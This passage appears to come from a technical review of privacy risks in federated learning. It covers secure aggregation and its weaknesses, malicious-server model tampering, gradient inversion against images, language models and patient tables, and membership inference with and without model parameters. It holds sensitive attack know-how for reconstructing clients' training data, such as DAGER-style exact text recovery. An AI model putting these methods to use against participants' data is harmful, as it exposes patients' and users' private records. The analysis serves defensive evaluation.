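Adding noise on the device removes the need to trust the server, but it reduces accuracy far more than adding noise on the server. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes the amount required for model updates as excessive. If each of 6,500 phones adds enough random noise to protect itself, the noise in the sum is about 80 times (the square root of 6,500) as large as if the server had added it once. Apple can tolerate the extra noise because it only wants to know what is popular.

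### Companies and hospitals

*Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) describes MELLODDY, a European project in which ten pharmaceutical companies trained a shared model without revealing their confidential data to one another. The platform used cryptography to combine the companies' gradients after every training step. The assumption that the server can read an individual company's gradient would therefore hold for MELLODDY only if this protection failed.

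In the simpler arrangement that the two Swedish healthcare providers planned, the central server would see each provider's parameters in every round, so the strong assumption is accurate there. It is unclear how many working hospital consortia use secure aggregation. An evaluator should find out how the server computes the average, since the term "federated" doesn't specify the method.

| System | Participants | Who can read one client's contribution | Secure aggregation | Differential privacy |
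|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gboard, 2023 to early 2024 | At least 6,500 phones per round for most models | Google's server, for most models | Two models | ε of 0.994 to 13.69 |
| Gboard, 2026 | 17.8 million uploads for one model | Only published programs in protected hardware | Not needed | ε of at most about 4.7 for one model |
| Apple's analytics | Devices that opted in; number not given | Apple receives noisy, anonymous answers | Not mentioned | Yes; ε not given |
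| MELLODDY | Ten pharmaceutical companies | Nobody, if the cryptography works | Yes | Not mentioned in the paper's abstract |
| Swedish pilot | Two healthcare providers | The central server | Not part of the design | Suggested by the regulator |

Client-level differential privacy, which hides a client's entire contribution, suits phones better than hospitals. Modest noise can hide one phone among 6,500 because it has little influence on the average. An organisation in a consortium of ten contributes a tenth of the result, so the noise needed to hide it would badly reduce the model's accuracy. Consortia can still use differential privacy to protect individual patients, but the organisations rely more on secure aggregation to protect themselves.

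### How secure aggregation hides an update

Suppose three clients hold the values 5, 8 and 2, and the server should learn only their sum. All arithmetic wraps around at 100, as on a clock with 100 hours. Each pair of clients secretly agrees on a random number. One client adds it to its value, and the other subtracts it.

| Client | Value | Random numbers | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +40 (with B), +73 (with C) | 18 |
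| B | 8 | −40 (with A), +16 (with C) | 84 |
| C | 2 | −73 (with A), −16 (with B) | 13 |

The server adds 18, 84 and 13 to get 115, which wraps around to 15, the correct sum. Each message on its own is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99, so it reveals nothing.

A real update has millions of entries, and each needs its own random numbers. Gboard's phones first limit the size of the update and round its entries to whole numbers so that the arithmetic works. If a phone loses its connection partway through, its random numbers no longer cancel, and the remaining phones must help the server remove them.

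### What secure aggregation leaves open

The protocol hides everything except the sum of the updates, so it does not protect two hospitals from each other, since each can subtract its own update from the sum to get the other's. With ten companies, nine would have to pool their updates to expose the tenth, which is less likely but still possible among competitors with a common rival. A formal threat model therefore has to include how many parties may collude.

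The server also normally decides who takes part. If it fills 99 of 100 places with fake clients, it can subtract their updates from the sum, leaving only the real client's update. Eichner and colleagues list such fake clients, known as Sybils, among the weaknesses of cryptographic aggregation. A phone cannot easily check whether the other participants exist. Members of a hospital consortium know one another, so adding a fake hospital would be much harder.

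A server can achieve something similar with real clients. It could send the same model to ten hospitals in one round and to nine of them in the next. If they use FedSGD on unchanged data, the difference between the two gradient sums is the gradient of the hospital left out of the second round.

Secure aggregation also does not add noise. In Gboard's two protected models, the server received the exact sum and added the noise afterwards. In a variant called distributed differential privacy, each phone adds a small share of the noise before masking its update, and only the sum contains the full amount. This avoids most of the accuracy loss of fully protecting each phone separately. Daly and colleagues report that Google used it with secure aggregation in its older system. The guarantee weakens if many participants are fake, because they can leave out their shares of the noise.

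### When the server alters the model

A gradient normally mixes the influence of many records, which makes it hard to recover any one of them. A malicious server can avoid this mixing in certain gradient entries by choosing the parameters so that only one record affects them.

A server can defeat secure aggregation by sending different models to different clients. It sends one client a model in which certain parameters respond to data, and sends the others a version in which they don't, so the others contribute zeros for those parameters. The sum then reveals the first client's contribution in those positions, even though the cryptography has worked correctly.

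Early attacks of this kind, mostly from 2022, made the conspicuous changes to the architecture or weights that Du and colleagues object to. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2023) notes that nearly all earlier papers had mentioned that clients might notice. Three attacks from 2025 and 2026 are designed to work without such architectural changes or under tighter limits.

The server in Gong and colleagues' work can choose the cut-offs that separate the records as long as clients rescale their inputs to a standard range of values, which is common practice.

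Peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, measures the quality of the reconstructed images. Each increase of 10 decibels means the average squared error is ten times smaller, and copies above about 40 decibels are usually hard to tell from the original by eye. The attack reached 67 to 121 decibels with 32 or 64 images per batch and 33 to 42 with 256 images, but it was tested on networks with only four layers.

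They also tested the attack against secure aggregation by sending a different model to each of ten clients. Reconstruction quality averaged more than 50 decibels. Their method reserves a separate part of the model for each client, so attacking all 6,500 phones in a Gboard round at once would be impractical with a small model. A server targeting one person would, in principle, need to reserve only one part. Differential privacy limited the attack more, reducing reconstruction quality to about 20 decibels at an ε of 10.

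*MAUI* (Dabholkar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) studies a setting where the server trains most of the model on public data and the clients then train only the last few layers. The clients therefore never send gradients for the early layers, which reveal the most about the raw input. To attack, the server prepares the model so that the last layers respond to few records at a time and an image can largely be determined from its internal representation. The public data must resemble the clients' data, but only loosely. A server that prepared its model on ordinary photographs could reconstruct faces.

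The attack could extract about 80% of the representations in a batch of eight and 26% to 37% in a batch of 512. Image quality was mostly between 17 and 25 decibels, far lower than Gong and colleagues achieved, but the attack was run on much larger networks.

*No More Guessing* addresses the difficulty of telling correct reconstructions from false ones, which is greater for tables than for photographs. A false reconstruction of a photograph usually looks wrong, but a false patient record may look plausible. The attack includes a mathematical test that the server can use to determine when it has isolated a single record. On census data, the attack recovered all 2,048 of a client's records within 11 rounds and confirmed them in the twelfth. An earlier method recovered nearly 1,000 correct records after four rounds, along with about 430 false ones that the attacker could not identify as false.

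| | Gong and colleagues | Dabholkar and colleagues | *No More Guessing* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server's knowledge | Inputs follow a standard scale | Similar public data | Range of each feature |
| What the client sends | Usually one gradient | Gradient of the last layers | Gradient over all its records, in several rounds |
| Main result | Near-perfect images in batches of up to 64 | 26% to 37% of a batch of 512 extracted | All 2,048 records recovered |
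| Models tested | Four-layer networks | Small and large image networks | Three-layer network |

These requirements are easier for an attacker to meet in a consortium than on phones. A hospital may join every round with the same patients, so a server could easily get 12 gradients from it. Gboard used a timer on the phone to enforce breaks of up to six days between contributions. With six-day breaks, 12 contributions would take at least 66 days, and the data would change as the owner kept typing. The phones also used FedAvg, which combines several training steps into one update.

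### Whether clients would notice

Du and colleagues expect clients to detect a malicious server, while *No More Guessing* assumes that clients do not check. Gong and colleagues warn of temporary intruders. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* that a fully compromised server is often unrealistic because operators usually keep servers in controlled environments.

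Clients that check the model for tampering can often find it. Dabholkar and colleagues measured how varied the weights within each part of a network are, from 0 if they are nearly identical to 1 if they all differ. Normally trained layers scored above 0.99, and layers altered by older attacks scored below 0.5. Clients can detect added layers even more easily, by comparing the model's structure with the agreed one. Dabholkar and colleagues' own attack avoids the suspicious patterns, but they chose it to pass their own check, so it may fail others.

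Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, examined newer attacks claimed to be much stealthier. They found that clients could still detect them from improbable weights or from unusual changes in the error and gradients during training. The checks need little computation and no change to the training protocol.

Wang and Li (2025) go further in *Hear No Evil*, arguing that these attacks cannot be both highly effective and stealthy in realistic settings. They consider models with common normalisation layers, which rescale values inside the network, and clients that use FedAvg. Both make it harder for a server to control what an update contains. Gong and colleagues have since reported better results under FedAvg than an earlier attack, but with only eight records per batch.

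They also tested their attack against five kinds of defence, none of which inspects the weights. The attack uses rows of identical weights and filters that pass their input on unchanged. Dabholkar and colleagues list both as warning signs, so their check might well catch the attack, but it would take an experiment to confirm this.

A client has to detect tampering before it sends its update, because the attack of Gong and colleagues needs only one round. A client that discovers the tampering afterwards can leave but cannot take its data back. Even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. If 6,500 phones each run one check per round for 2,000 rounds, an error rate of one in 10,000 would produce 1,300 false alarms in 13 million checks.

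This evidence supports Du and colleagues where clients run such checks. A hospital with technical staff can save and test each model it receives. It can also compare the model's fingerprint with the fingerprints of other members' models, which would expose a server that sends members different models. A phone owner can't realistically do this and depends on the app, but the company that runs the server often writes the app too. A check in the app would help against an intruder who has breached only the server, but the company could remove the check in its next update.

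### What published code and attestation change

Outsiders who can read the company's code can check whether the company keeps its promises. In Gboard's older system, phone owners could, with substantial effort, inspect the app to see whether it used secure aggregation, but they could not check what ran on the server. Published client code makes this inspection easier, but it does not show which model the server sent to a particular phone on a particular day.

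Attestation lets outsiders check the server as well. In Google's new system, the phone confirms before uploading that only programs in a public log can read its data, and researchers can examine those programs without owning a participating phone. Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* states that third parties could discover any violation of the system's privacy properties if the hardware works correctly. The log gives little protection unless someone examines the programs in it.

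In this system, an operator gains much less by altering the model, because individual gradients never leave the protected hardware and the differential privacy guarantee holds for any starting parameters. Fake phones do not help much either, because the program adds all the noise itself rather than having each phone add a share.

The operator can still load settings while the program runs, and these do not appear in the log. An auditor therefore has to confirm that the program's guarantee holds for any settings the operator could load. Attestation also cannot rule out side channels, where an attacker infers secrets from signs such as how long a computation takes.

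### Clients that attack other clients

Even when the updates are protected from the server, a client can still work out the others' combined update from consecutive versions of the shared model. Yue and colleagues study what they call a "maliciously curious" client, which also sends manipulated updates to make this combined update more revealing. The server may think this client is trying to ruin the model, but the client wants the others' data.

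Some researchers consider a malicious client a more realistic attacker than a corrupt server because it is easier to introduce and harder to spot. This argument holds for an open system that anyone with a phone can join. It is less convincing when the clients are ten known companies under contract, although one of them could employ a dishonest engineer or suffer a breach.

Existing defences can make this attack more effective. Servers often use robust aggregation rules, which discard unusual updates or reduce their influence, to stop clients from damaging the model. Yue and colleagues found that a poorly chosen defence could improve the quality of the reconstructed images by 10% to 15% compared with no defence. This may be partly because some robust rules keep only one or a few typical updates, so the change in the shared model mixes fewer clients' data.

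In a consortium of hospitals, an aggregation rule that drops outliers protects the model if one hospital's data are faulty, but it may also leave the remaining hospitals more exposed to a curious member. Anyone testing such a system should run the reconstruction attack from a client's position with the chosen aggregation rule, since a test with plain averaging could understate the leak.

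## Whether ordinary training updates reveal the data behind them

When an honest-but-curious server can see a single client's update, as Google's server could for most Gboard models until early 2024, what it can recover depends largely on the kind of data and how the client trained. Attacks on photographs usually fail in experiments that resemble ordinary training, but attacks on text often succeed.

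### Matching the gradient

The server knows the parameters w that it sent out and the gradient g that the client returned. It starts with a dummy input x′, such as an image of random static, and computes the gradient this input would have produced. It then adjusts the dummy to bring its gradient a little closer to the client's, and repeats this thousands of times. Ren and Zhang (2026), in *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning*, write the aim as

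x̂ = arg minₓ′ ‖∇L(w, x′) − g‖²,

where L is the model's error and x̂ is the input whose gradient has the smallest squared distance from g.

Zhu, Liu and Han introduced this method in 2019, and most later attacks on images refine it. Many compare only the directions of the two gradients. They also tend to assume the server has the labels, which it can often infer from the gradient beforehand.

An attack of this kind can fail because the gradient doesn't contain enough information to identify the input, or because the search settles on a poor match when a better one exists. The client is much less safe in the second case, since someone may find a better way to search.

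### Small images under more realistic training

Du and colleagues tested two versions of the attack on small photographs. One adjusts the pixels directly, and the other adjusts the input of a generator that has learned to produce similar images. They scored the results with LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look to people. Identical images score 0, and Du and colleagues consider reconstructions above 0.1 nearly unrecognisable.

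In the first experiment, the client held four images from CIFAR-10 or eight from CIFAR-100 and trained on all of them at every step.

| Local steps | CIFAR-10, pixels | CIFAR-10, generator | CIFAR-100, pixels | CIFAR-100, generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.005 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.040 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.150 | 0.155 | 0.117 | 0.121 |
| 8 | 0.252 | 0.198 | 0.227 | 0.185 |

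After several steps, a server that treats the total change as one gradient searches for an image that matches the wrong target.

A server that knows the client's training settings can imitate the client's steps, but this hardly helped the attack when Du and colleagues tested it on clients who divided their data into mini-batches. With ten mini-batches of CIFAR-10 images, the pixel attack's error was 0.143 when the server knew the settings (level 3 in their ranking of assumptions) and 0.145 when it did not. The number of steps affected the error far more, and ten is a small number for a client with thousands of records.

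Larger batches and larger images also weakened the attacks. With a single gradient from ResNet-18, a common image classifier, the attacks worked well for batches of fewer than 30 images and resolutions below 64 × 64 pixels. Du and colleagues also found that the pixel attack recovered 67% of the images in batches of five, 4% in batches of 20 and none in batches of 50. But in batches of 20 it still recovered the most exposed image nearly half the time, so the average understates the risk to some people. Even recognisable reconstructions often lost the most important details. One reconstructed clock had the right outline but did not show the time.

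When Du and colleagues attacked nine image classifiers over 100 rounds of FedAvg, the attack worked only in the early rounds. For one classifier, VGG-11, reconstruction quality stayed below 10 decibels after about 15 rounds. Their explanation is that early in training, the gradient responds smoothly to small changes in the image, which gives the search a slope to follow. Later, the gradient changes more erratically and the search gets stuck. If that explanation is right, a trained model's updates may still contain the information even when the search fails to recover it.

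Another of their results supports this. On GoogLeNet, an older classifier, matching the full gradient gave an error of 0.205, while matching only the part from one block of layers, with 2.27% of the parameters, reduced the error to 0.088. The full gradient includes that part and so contains at least as much information, which means the error was higher because the search was harder.

### Compressing and blurring the update

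Clients often compress their updates to save bandwidth, which also removes information. Du and colleagues found that rounding each value in the update to two bits defeated the strongest attacks and lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 by at most 5%. Keeping only the largest values or adding random noise also worked in most cases, but capping the size of the values had almost no effect.

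The conclusion that such measures "easily defend" against inversion depends on Du and colleagues treating an accuracy loss of up to 30% as acceptable, which few hospitals would do. An attack designed to withstand altered gradients also did better in one case, reaching an error of 0.091 on a Swin model trained on CIFAR-100 even though the client sent only the largest entries. That error is just inside the range that Du and colleagues consider recognisable.

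Noise can also make the final model worse. For a simple class of error functions, Ren and Zhang prove an upper limit on how much worse it can be with DP-SGD. The limit grows with the square of the noise level.

### When two inputs produce the same gradient

Du and colleagues also argue mathematically that large batches are safe. The gradient of a model with p parameters consists of p numbers, while a batch of B images with D values each contains B × D unknowns. Their theorem states that if p is smaller than B × D, at least one other batch produces exactly the same gradient. They conclude that even a perfect search could not reconstruct the data accurately.

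A second solution shows that the answer is not unique, but it might look almost the same as the first. The proof assumes that the second solution is a slightly rescaled copy of the original, which for a photograph means a slightly brighter version. A server that found the brighter photograph would still have seen the client's picture. Other solutions could look like static, and an attacker who knows that the client holds photographs would discard them.

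The proof also has a gap. With fewer equations than unknowns, some small change to the input leaves the gradient unchanged to a first approximation, but rescaling is not necessarily such a change. Having fewer equations than unknowns also doesn't guarantee a second exact solution for every input. For example, x² + y² = 0 is one equation with two unknowns, but it has only one real solution.

The theorem does not explain why the attacks failed. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters and a CIFAR image has 3,072 values, so a batch would need more than 3,500 images to meet the theorem's condition. The attacks failed at 50 images, and the largest single image tested, at 512 × 512 pixels, has fewer than 800,000 values. Du and colleagues expect the practical limit to be much lower than the theoretical one, but they support this only with experiments.

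### Testing whether the search has anything to follow

Valadi and colleagues tried to separate missing information from a failed search. They did this with a feasibility probe, which an evaluator who has the client's real image can run without carrying out a full attack:

1. Blend random static x₀ gradually into the real image x*, using x(α) = (1 − α)x₀ + αx* as α goes from 0 to 1.
2. At regular points along this path, measure how much the next step toward the real image improves the match between the gradients.
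3. Take ten random steps of the same length from the same point and measure how much each of them improves it.
4. Record whether any random step does better than the step toward the real image.

The non-specificity rate is the share of cases in which at least one random step beats the step toward the real image. At 0, the gradient always favours the real image over the random alternatives. If the step toward the real image were no better than a random one, at least one of the ten random steps would beat it 10 times out of 11, a rate of about 0.91.

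Valadi and colleagues used the probe on three object detectors, models that locate things in a picture. They gave the attacker a single image per update and the correct labels. The outcome depended on whether batch normalisation ran in training mode, which uses the statistics of the current data, or in inference mode, which uses fixed averages from earlier training.

| Detector | Non-specificity, training mode | Non-specificity, inference mode | What the full attack recovered |
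|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-nano | 0.97 | 0.00 | Faint structure, in inference mode only |
| RetinaNet | 0.88 | 0.68 | Nothing recognisable |
| DETR | 0.91 | 0.91 | Nothing recognisable |

In training mode, the rates are close to what chance would produce, so a search that starts from random noise has almost nothing to guide it. Valadi and colleagues suggest this is because the normalisation depends on the image the attacker is trying to find. Clients normally train YOLOv8-nano in training mode, so the successful attack does not reflect ordinary use. That attack was also easy to miss, because the mismatch changed by only about one part in ten billion along the whole path, and with standard numerical precision the attack produced a uniform image.

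### Small differences in the model

The order of operations inside a model can also determine whether the attack works. ResNet-18 exists in two versions with the same depth, width and capacity. The pre-activation version normalises values before each convolution (the operation that picks out visual patterns), and the original post-activation version normalises them afterwards. Valadi and colleagues attacked both with batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images in training mode. They recovered recognisable content from the pre-activation version but none from the post-activation version. When the client used inference mode, the post-activation version became vulnerable too.

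To make the failures more convincing, they strengthened the attack. Clients often report running averages of their normalisation statistics, which mix 90% of the old average with 10% of the current batch's value. The server knows the old average because it sent it out. It can therefore recover the batch's exact mean as

batch mean = 10 × new average − 9 × old average,

and look for images that have this mean inside the network. The calculation is exact only if the client takes a single step. It improved the reconstructions from the pre-activation model but still revealed nothing recognisable from the other.

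An evaluation that identifies its model only as "ResNet-18" therefore omits important information. Du and colleagues did recover small images from a ResNet-18, and they cite the original post-activation design. Their models' random starting parameters may help explain why the two results disagree, as may differences in normalisation mode or other settings.

Valadi and colleagues then tested five modern classifiers on ordinary photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, again with one image per update. The attack recovered recognisable structure only from Swin-T, which processes an image in small windows, and this was limited to rough shapes and colours. With two images in the batch, the reconstruction was almost entirely noise. Swin-T's successor, SwinV2-T, revealed only traces of colour. But when the researchers adapted both models to small CIFAR-10 images by making the first layers discard less detail,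 the attack reconstructed the images accurately. Success on a model adapted to small images therefore does not reliably predict success on the same model at full size.

### How far the negative results reach

Valadi and colleagues concluded that inversion is improbable for modern image models in their usual configurations after testing an attacker with several advantages, including known labels and usually a single image per update. They also picked images that seemed especially vulnerable. But they tested only one target image per setting, and they chose the image for the full-size classifiers by attacking Swin-T, so the other models might have leaked more of a different image.

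Their attacker was also limited to following the protocol, with no generator or other learned model of what the client's images look like. They acknowledge that an earlier attack with such help reconstructed full-size images from vision transformers, the family that includes Swin-T. They also warn that medical-imaging projects often use small networks, low resolutions and pre-activation designs, which resemble the configurations that leaked. A hospital consortium can't assume that the reassuring results apply to its scans.

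The probe is less useful for large images. At 224 × 224 pixels, it gave a rate of 0 for every classifier, including those that resisted the full attack. It also tests only whether gradient matching has a signal to follow. A rate near 0.91 means gradient matching will probably fail, but another method might still extract the same information.

Five of the seven researchers work at Scaleout Systems, a Swedish federated learning company with a commercial interest in showing that the technology is safe. Independent replication would therefore be useful, and their published code makes it easier.

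### Recovering text exactly

Gradient matching works poorly on text because, as *SOMP* (2026) explains, words are discrete. An attacker can't change one word into another by small steps, as they could when adjusting the brightness of a pixel. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. Attackers usually adjust the embeddings instead, then replace each with the nearest real token, according to *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026). *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) reports that some later attacks also used a second language model to favour plausible sentences. One of them, LAMP, recovered about 73% of the words from a single short sentence on GPT-2 but only 9% from a batch of eight.

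The attack in *DAGER* (2024) recovered every word of the same batches. It uses the structure of the attention layers, which let a language model relate the words of a text to one another. For one weight matrix W in such a layer, the gradient is

∂L/∂W = Zᵀ (∂L/∂Q),

where Z contains one embedding per token in the client's text and Q is the output that W produces. Each column of the gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the client's embeddings. If the text has fewer tokens than the model's width d, the length of an embedding, these sums fill only a small part of the space of possible embeddings. Similarly, two arrows in three-dimensional space define a flat plane, and a third arrow in a random direction almost never lies in it.

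The server can therefore check each token in the vocabulary (about 50,000 for GPT-2) and keep those whose embeddings lie in the space defined by the gradient. It then orders them by extending each sentence one token at a time and checking every extension against the next layer's gradient. This works well for models that read from left to right, because the values at each position depend only on the words so far. The attack is harder on models such as BERT, which read the whole sentence at once. On such models, it recovered only 37% of the words from batches of eight film reviews.

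The honest-but-curious server needs no labels and no similar text. The attack is limited mainly by the number of tokens, but a larger model can leak more. With GPT-2, whose width is 768, the attack recovered 98% of the words from 32 film reviews but only 3% from 64. With Llama-2, whose width is 4,096, it recovered more than 99% from 128 reviews.

Two conditions that protected images made little difference for text. Fine-tuning GPT-2 before the attack barely changed the results. Under FedAvg, a client with 16 reviews made ten passes in batches of four, or 40 local steps, and the server still recovered 95% of the words. This is probably because the steps were small and the embeddings hardly changed. With steps five times as large, recovery fell to 84%.

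Du and colleagues considered the threat to language models limited, partly because training can involve very large batches, such as 3.2 million tokens for GPT-3. But a client that fine-tunes an existing model on its own documents may use far fewer tokens. A law firm could stay below the limit if it trained on a handful of short memos in one round, but not if it trained on thousands of contracts.

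### Text attacks in 2026

The test for matching tokens requires precise gradients, so small errors can defeat it. Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, replaced the yes-or-no test with a search. Their attacker adjusts an embedding until it lies as close as possible to the spaces defined by the gradients of 15 layers. They tested it on Gemma-3-4B, a language model from Google, using sequences of 16 tokens. The table gives the overlap with the original words when the client adds random noise of standard deviation σ to every entry of the gradient:

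| Noise σ | *DAGER*, one sequence | Kalikman and colleagues, one sequence | Kalikman and colleagues, eight sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 98.8% | 92.2% |
| 0.00001 | 0% | 97.4% | 83.9% |
| 0.0001 | 0% | 94.1% | 27.8% |
| 0.001 | 0% | 71.1% | 19.4% |

Storing the gradients in a less precise 16-bit format also reduced the older attack's success to zero, but lowered the new attack's only from 99.1% to 94.5%. A developer who had tested only the older attack would have concluded that a little noise, or even rounding, was enough protection.

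Kalikman and colleagues describe this as the first successful reconstruction despite differential privacy. They added the same kind of noise but reported no cap on each record's influence and no ε, so the test does not show that the attack defeats a meaningful privacy guarantee. The model's accuracy stayed about the same until σ exceeded 0.01, ten times the highest level at which they ran the attack, so a developer could apparently add more noise with little loss of accuracy. The results do not show how much text the attack would then recover. The attacker also needs to know the number of sequences and the length of each.

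In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) exceeded the token limit with an attack run by an ordinary client. The client works out the average gradient of all the other clients, assembles candidate sentences and keeps those whose gradients fit the average. It then subtracts the gradients of the confirmed sentences and searches the remainder for more.

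In one test on a model of width 768, the averaged update combined 128 film-review sentences from four clients, with up to 2,048 tokens in total. The attacker recovered 51 sentences exactly in the first pass and 49 more after repeated subtraction. Accuracy was lower for long text, and at 96 tokens per sequence, a third of the sentences the attacker accepted were wrong.

The full method works only on models with a parallel-residual layout, such as the open Pythia and GPT-J models. Shrikanth and colleagues say that clients use FedAvg, but their main setup averages one raw gradient per client, which is FedSGD. They also report the same recovery across 20 settings with different numbers of local steps and step sizes. Every level of noise they tested reduced exact recovery to zero. Noise had the same effect on the 2024 attack until Kalikman and colleagues improved on it, so it may not keep protecting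 against this attack either.

### Patient records and other tables

None of these image or text experiments covers tabular data, the most relevant kind for many hospitals, including the two in the Swedish pilot. Du and colleagues list, but did not test, a 2023 attack on tabular data by Vero and colleagues that needs only an honest-but-curious server and basic information.

With a simple model such as logistic regression, the server can calculate a patient's whole record from the gradient, without any search. Logistic regression multiplies each of the patient's values by a weight, adds a constant, and turns the total into a probability. If the model predicts a readmission probability of 0.8 for a patient who did return, the gradient for the constant is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and the gradient for each weight is −0.2 times the patient's corresponding value. If the gradient for the age weight is −13.4,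 dividing it by −0.2 gives an age of 67.

With more patients, the gradient contains only sums or averages over them. A model with 20 variables and a constant term has a gradient of 21 numbers. If the client trained on 1,000 patients, the server would have to determine 20,000 values and 1,000 outcomes from those 21 numbers. Unlike in the image experiments, the unknowns outnumber the equations, and entirely different patients can produce the same gradient. The protection weakens if the client sends a new gradient for the same patients in every round, because each one adds 21 equations. It is also weaker for neural networks, which have many more parameters. The attack in *No More Guessing* succeeded against such a network, but its server had altered the model.

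### The assumptions that matter most

The number of records behind an update has the most consistent effect on how much it reveals. An update computed from a single patient record can expose that record completely, while one summed over many patients may reveal little about any of them. Swin-T stopped leaking when a second image was added, and the 2024 text attack failed once the number of tokens from the client approached the model's width. An experiment with one record per update is therefore little evidence of the risk to a client that trains on thousands, unless it also measures how quickly recovery declines as records are added.

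The type of data matters almost as much because it determines which other conditions offer protection. Several local training steps or a well-trained model can defeat attacks that search for an image's pixels, but neither stopped attacks from recovering text. Du and colleagues' finding that inversion is "easily defensible" is reasonable for the image attacks they tested, but a company that fine-tunes a language model on private messages cannot rely on it.

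For images, the next most important factor is the model's internal design. Researchers rarely include the normalisation mode or the order of operations in the threat model, although changing either can make a failed attack succeed. The server's knowledge of the client's training settings gets more attention, but it made almost no difference in the one direct comparison.

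## How much access to the model's parameters adds

In ordinary federated learning, every client receives all of the shared model's parameters, even if secure aggregation hides each client's update. An outsider usually gets less. For example, a doctor who queries a hospital consortium's readmission model may see only a prediction ("will return") or perhaps a probability (82%), while each member hospital has the model's weights and can keep a copy from every earlier round. Researchers disagree about how much the weights help with membership inference once an attacker knows the model's error on a record.

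### The argument that the error is enough

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, argued that the best possible membership test needs only the model's error on the target record. Training is partly random, so the same records can produce many different models. They assumed that the probability of ending up with particular parameters θ depends only on the total training error:

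P(θ) ∝ exp(−(1/T) Σᵢ ℓ(θ, zᵢ)),

where ℓ(θ, zᵢ) is the model's error on training record zᵢ, and T controls how random the training is.

To test a record z, the attacker compares how probable θ would be with z in the training data and without it. The other records contribute the same factor to both probabilities, so they cancel out and leave the score

s = (τ(z) − ℓ(θ, z)) / T.

Here τ(z) is roughly the typical error on z among models that did not train on it. The parameters affect the score only through the error, so an attacker who can get the error from a query gains nothing by also seeing the parameters.

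Suppose T is 1 and half of the candidates are members. If the model's error on a patient's record is 0.1 and the typical error is 2.0, s is 1.9 and the probability of membership is 1/(1 + e^(−1.9)), or 87%. If the typical error is also 0.1, the record is easy to predict and the probability stays at 50%.

The theorem assumes that the attacker can estimate τ(z), which in practice often requires training comparison models on similar data. It also applies to a single finished model, but a participant may have a copy from every round. Jebreel and colleagues cite the theorem as a reason to leave white-box attacks out of their review, so their case for the exclusion depends partly on whether its assumption holds.

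### The objection from ordinary training

Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) object in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* that ordinary training does not produce models with these probabilities. The assumption suits a method that adds carefully scaled noise at every step and gradually shrinks the steps towards zero. Developers normally use stochastic gradient descent, which takes a limited number of often large steps and gets its randomness from which records end up in each batch.

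They instead analysed how stochastic gradient descent behaves once it settles near a minimum of the training error. The probability of particular parameters then also depends on their distance from the minimum and on the gradient and curvature of the error. These additional terms do not cancel when the attacker compares training with and without z. The best test therefore includes two further quantities:

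‖H⁻¹∇ℓ(θ, z)‖² and (H⁻¹∇L₀(θ)) · (H⁻¹∇ℓ(θ, z)),

where H, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the training error and L₀ is the error on the other training records. The first quantity measures how strongly z pulls on the parameters, and the second whether the other records pull in the same direction. An attacker needs the parameters to calculate either.

Under this theory, a low error still suggests membership, but how much weight the attacker should give it varies from record to record. The parameters help the attacker decide that weight.

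The newer derivation makes its own assumptions, namely that the error is bowl-shaped near the minimum and that removing one record changes neither the curvature nor the lowest error. Suri and colleagues expect this to hold for typical records but not for outliers, which are often the most exposed. The formula also fails if the training error reaches zero, as it nearly does in many overfitted models. Suri and colleagues' objection shows that the 2019 theorem does not apply to ordinary training, but experiments are still needed to measure how much an attacker gains from the parameters.

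### Testing the two kinds of access

Suri and colleagues turned their formula into an attack and compared it with LiRA, the leading query-based attack. The table gives the share of members each attack found at a false positive rate of 0.1%:

| Data | LiRA | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100 (shopping records) | 0.98% | 7.52% |
| Handwritten digits, odd or even | 0.63% | 0.51% |
| Pictures of clothing | 0.63% | 0.89% |

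The white-box attacker also knew every training record except the target. To separate this advantage from access to the parameters, Suri and colleagues gave a query-based attack the same knowledge and compared the two attacks on a smaller set of shopping records. They measured how often each attack ranked a random member above a random non-member, where guessing would score 0.5. The white-box attack scored 0.791 and the query-based attack scored 0.737, so they attribute most of the gain to the parameters.

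This comparison does not settle the dispute, because the query-based attacks may have used the additional knowledge poorly. A version of LiRA adapted to use this knowledge scored 0.633, compared with 0.767 for ordinary LiRA. Suri and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how well the best possible query-based attack would do.

Real attackers would also rarely know all the other records. On the smaller set of shopping records, the white-box attack found 19.09% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1% when it knew all the other records, 4.17% when it knew 90% of them and 0.86% when it knew 60%. LiRA found 2.79%. A hospital that contributed 60% of a consortium's data would therefore have done better with LiRA, even with access to the model's parameters.

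The attack also takes a lot of computation. The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so it would have about 120 trillion entries for ResNet-18, which has 11 million parameters. Suri and colleagues used very small networks, and an approximation that avoids storing the Hessian still took 85 seconds per record, so for now the method is more useful to an auditor than to a curious participant.

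Parameters can help more when the attacker knows little else. Golbari and colleagues compared LiRA with their own white-box attack on CINIC-10, a set of small photographs, at a false positive rate of 0.01%. When the attacker knew the training settings, had data from the right distribution and knew the share of members, LiRA found 7.59% of members and the white-box attack found 3.67%. Without this knowledge, LiRA found 2.27% and the white-box attack found 5.32%. The white-box attack's apparent improvement may come from the larger pool of candidates in the second test. LiRA's decline is more relevant here because it shows that parameters can partly make up for missing knowledge. Someone who downloads a public model is likely to lack this knowledge, whereas a consortium member often knows the training settings and has similar data.

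### Gradients and repeated snapshots

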